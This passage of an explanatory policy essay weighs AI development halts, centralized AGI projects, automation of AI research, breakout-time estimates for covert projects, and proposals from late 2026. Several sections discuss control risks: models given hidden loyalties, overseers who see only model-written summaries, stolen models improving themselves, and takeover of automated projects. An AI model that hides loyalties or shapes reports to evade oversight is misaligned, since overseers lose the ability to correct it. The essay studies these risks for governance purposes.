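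Restricting too much is easier to correct than restricting too little, because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't withdraw a model that has spread. It still can't recover the benefits lost while the restriction was in force. This difference supports early steps that impose little burden more clearly than it supports an immediate halt. Barnett mostly recommends steps of that kind: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and building the diplomatic contacts that a later agreement would need.

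Some people would rather delay a halt so that AI systems can first help with alignment, the problem of making AI reliably act as its developers intend. If AI could do that research quickly, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be capable or trustworthy enough to solve the hardest problems. Waiting would also make the halt harder to enforce, since a model that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too.

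As of December 2026, people still direct frontier AI research, but agents do much of the rest, and downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their draft would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that the technical situation could deteriorate. A halt that started now would have to assume that anyone who broke the rules could use existing models as research assistants, though it could still prevent the development of better ones.

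### Should an approved project automate its own research?

If an approved project automates its research, it creates the model whose theft would do most to end its monopoly. Clymer and colleagues warn that a stolen copy could continue to improve itself. A project that refuses to automate needs many more human researchers, who can take what they learn elsewhere, and it may fall behind a less scrupulous secret rival.

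The difficulty of this choice depends on how well the regime controls everyone else. If it caps outsiders effectively, the project can move slowly. Hausenloy and colleagues want the project to start with models about as capable as existing ones, and to stop building if it can't prove them safe. But if models or chips have already leaked, the project will be under pressure to automate to stay ahead. It would then be creating a more valuable model when it had the most reason to doubt its own security.

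*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends setting limits on automated researchers in advance for a project run by the US government. A board of technical experts would decide how much authority these systems could have, and oversight would increase as they sped up the work. Technical staff would report to the leadership regularly, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever effective compute rose by a set factor. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, and OpenAI's safety framework uses a factor of two.

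If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, effective compute doubles about every seven and a half months without any new chips. If automation made research ten times as fast, effective compute would double every 23 days, or nearly four times between quarterly reports. An automated project therefore needs rules that require a report after a set amount of progress, because overseers who relied only on scheduled reports would fall far behind.

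In return, automation gives the project a larger lead. A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, while the project can keep improving it with far more chips than the thief has. Forethought values a lead mainly because it lets the leader slow down, and thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

The project could also use its models to help inspectors search code, chip sales and power records for violations. Hendrycks and Khoja list AI-assisted inspection of data centres among the measures that would make deterrence more stable. AI Frontiers objects that such tools don't yet exist and may come too late. That objection is weaker for ordinary code review, which AI already does well, than for proving that a rival has declared all its chips.

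The value of the lead depends on the danger. A better model helps defenders find software flaws before attackers do. It helps less against weapons that are cheap to use and very hard to defend against, and Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example. The lead also might not protect anyone if a thief used the stolen model to build a superintelligence that nobody could control.

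A monopoly has one security advantage over a company, because it doesn't have to sell access to its best model. It could keep the research-capable version on a single isolated site, where few people can reach the weights, and release only weaker models to the public. That seems the safest way to automate, but it gives up a lot of revenue and public benefit, and it offers little protection if the host country decides to seize the site.

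### How much time would a leak save a covert project?

An example can show how a leaked model would change breakout time, the time a violator needs from starting forbidden work to reaching a dangerous capability. Suppose a covert project has 1,000 H100s, and a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with the methods known at the start. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for each chip, training would take about 32 years.

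The project can do better by improving its methods first. If its research cuts the compute needed by a factor of *r* each year, and it does research for *t* years before it starts training, then

breakout time = *t* + 32/*r*^*t*

The project chooses the *t* that makes the total shortest, so it starts training once another month of research would save less than a month of training.

Before the leak, the project has 25 human researchers and advances at a tenth of the 3×-a-year pace, which makes *r* about 1.12. After the leak, it has five people and a model that can do all the research. As in the slow-corporations essay, each automated researcher needs a fifth of an H100. The project divides its chips between these researchers and their experiments to maximise progress under the equal-weights formula for research output. The result depends on ε, which measures how easily labour can replace compute.

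The last column uses Grimes's model of how secrets get out and assumes that each team member has a 1 percent chance of exposing the project in any year.

| Case | Yearly fall in compute needed | Breakout time | Chance that a member exposes it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, 25 researchers | 1.12× | 20 years | 99% |
| Leak, ε = 0.5 | 1.2× | 15 years | 51% |
| Leak, ε = 1 | 2.2× | 5 years | 23% |
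| Leak, ε = 2 | 250× | 1 year | 5% |

If compute is a tight bottleneck, as at ε = 0.5, the leaked model saves only about five years, and the shortage of chips provides most of the protection. But the chance of exposure still falls by about half, because fewer people know the secret. At ε = 1 the project takes a quarter as long as before, and its members will probably keep the secret until it succeeds. This last case requires far faster progress than the published best guesses, so it is more a warning about the formula's range than a forecast.

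The example favours the project by assuming that methods developed on 1,000 chips will work in its final training run, but it also assumes that the leaked model never gets better at research, which hurts the project. Both assumptions matter less than the value of ε, which nobody has measured well.

None of this applies to a state that breaks the agreement openly. If it took over a monitored site with 100,000 H100s, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in just under four months using existing methods. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can go on using AI. They think that if governments instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving far more time to intervene.

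### Who could refuse or report?

Automation removes staff who might refuse orders or report the project to outsiders, which matters in an approved project as well as a covert one. A leader who wanted to give a model hidden loyalties would normally need help from engineers, and others might notice the change. If agents write the code, run the tests and prepare the reports, a handful of people could make the change. An automated project would also be easier for an outside government or faction to take over, because it would no longer depend on a large staff who could walk out.

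Hastings-Woodhouse recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and a formal dissent channel, in which a representative speaks for staff who want to stay anonymous. Urgent warnings could go through a system modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to grave threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

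These channels are useful only if somebody has something to report. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical teams working directly with the models to notice dangers first. After automation, those teams might see only summaries that the models have written. A project would therefore need to employ people to read logs and question decisions even after it stops needing them for research. It could also use AI auditors, but only if someone other than the project's leaders controls them.

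The three designs distribute power differently. A halt stops anyone from building the most dangerous systems, but gives governments new powers to track researchers and centralise computing. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse those powers, but think the current race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

A single project deliberately creates that concentration and has to rely on its constitution to contain it. Under Forethought's proposal, the United States could decide most questions alone, but releasing weights or changing a model's basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Those rules protect the other founders only if the kill switches work and the United States, which would host half the computing, can't disable them. Deterrence by sabotage limits what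 states can do to each other, but it doesn't stop a small group from taking control inside a state.

### What governments and companies were proposing in late 2026

Three prominent American proposals from late 2026 stop well short of these designs, and none of them restricts what individual researchers may work on. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, is a set of voluntary commitments aimed at firms. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors might notice if a company handed its research decisions to AI, but a voluntary accord can't force the company to stop.

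The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, targets both firms and models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Of these measures, that limit is closest to the kind of control a halt would need. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown more than 20-fold by then.

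OpenAI's proposal applies to models. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike a cap on training compute, such a limit would stay effective as algorithms improved.

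Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects that a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. Faraday's developers used reinforcement learning to improve its research skills, so a model could stay within the limit while becoming much better at AI research.

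Chips are the subject of a separate measure, the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access, which is already in force.
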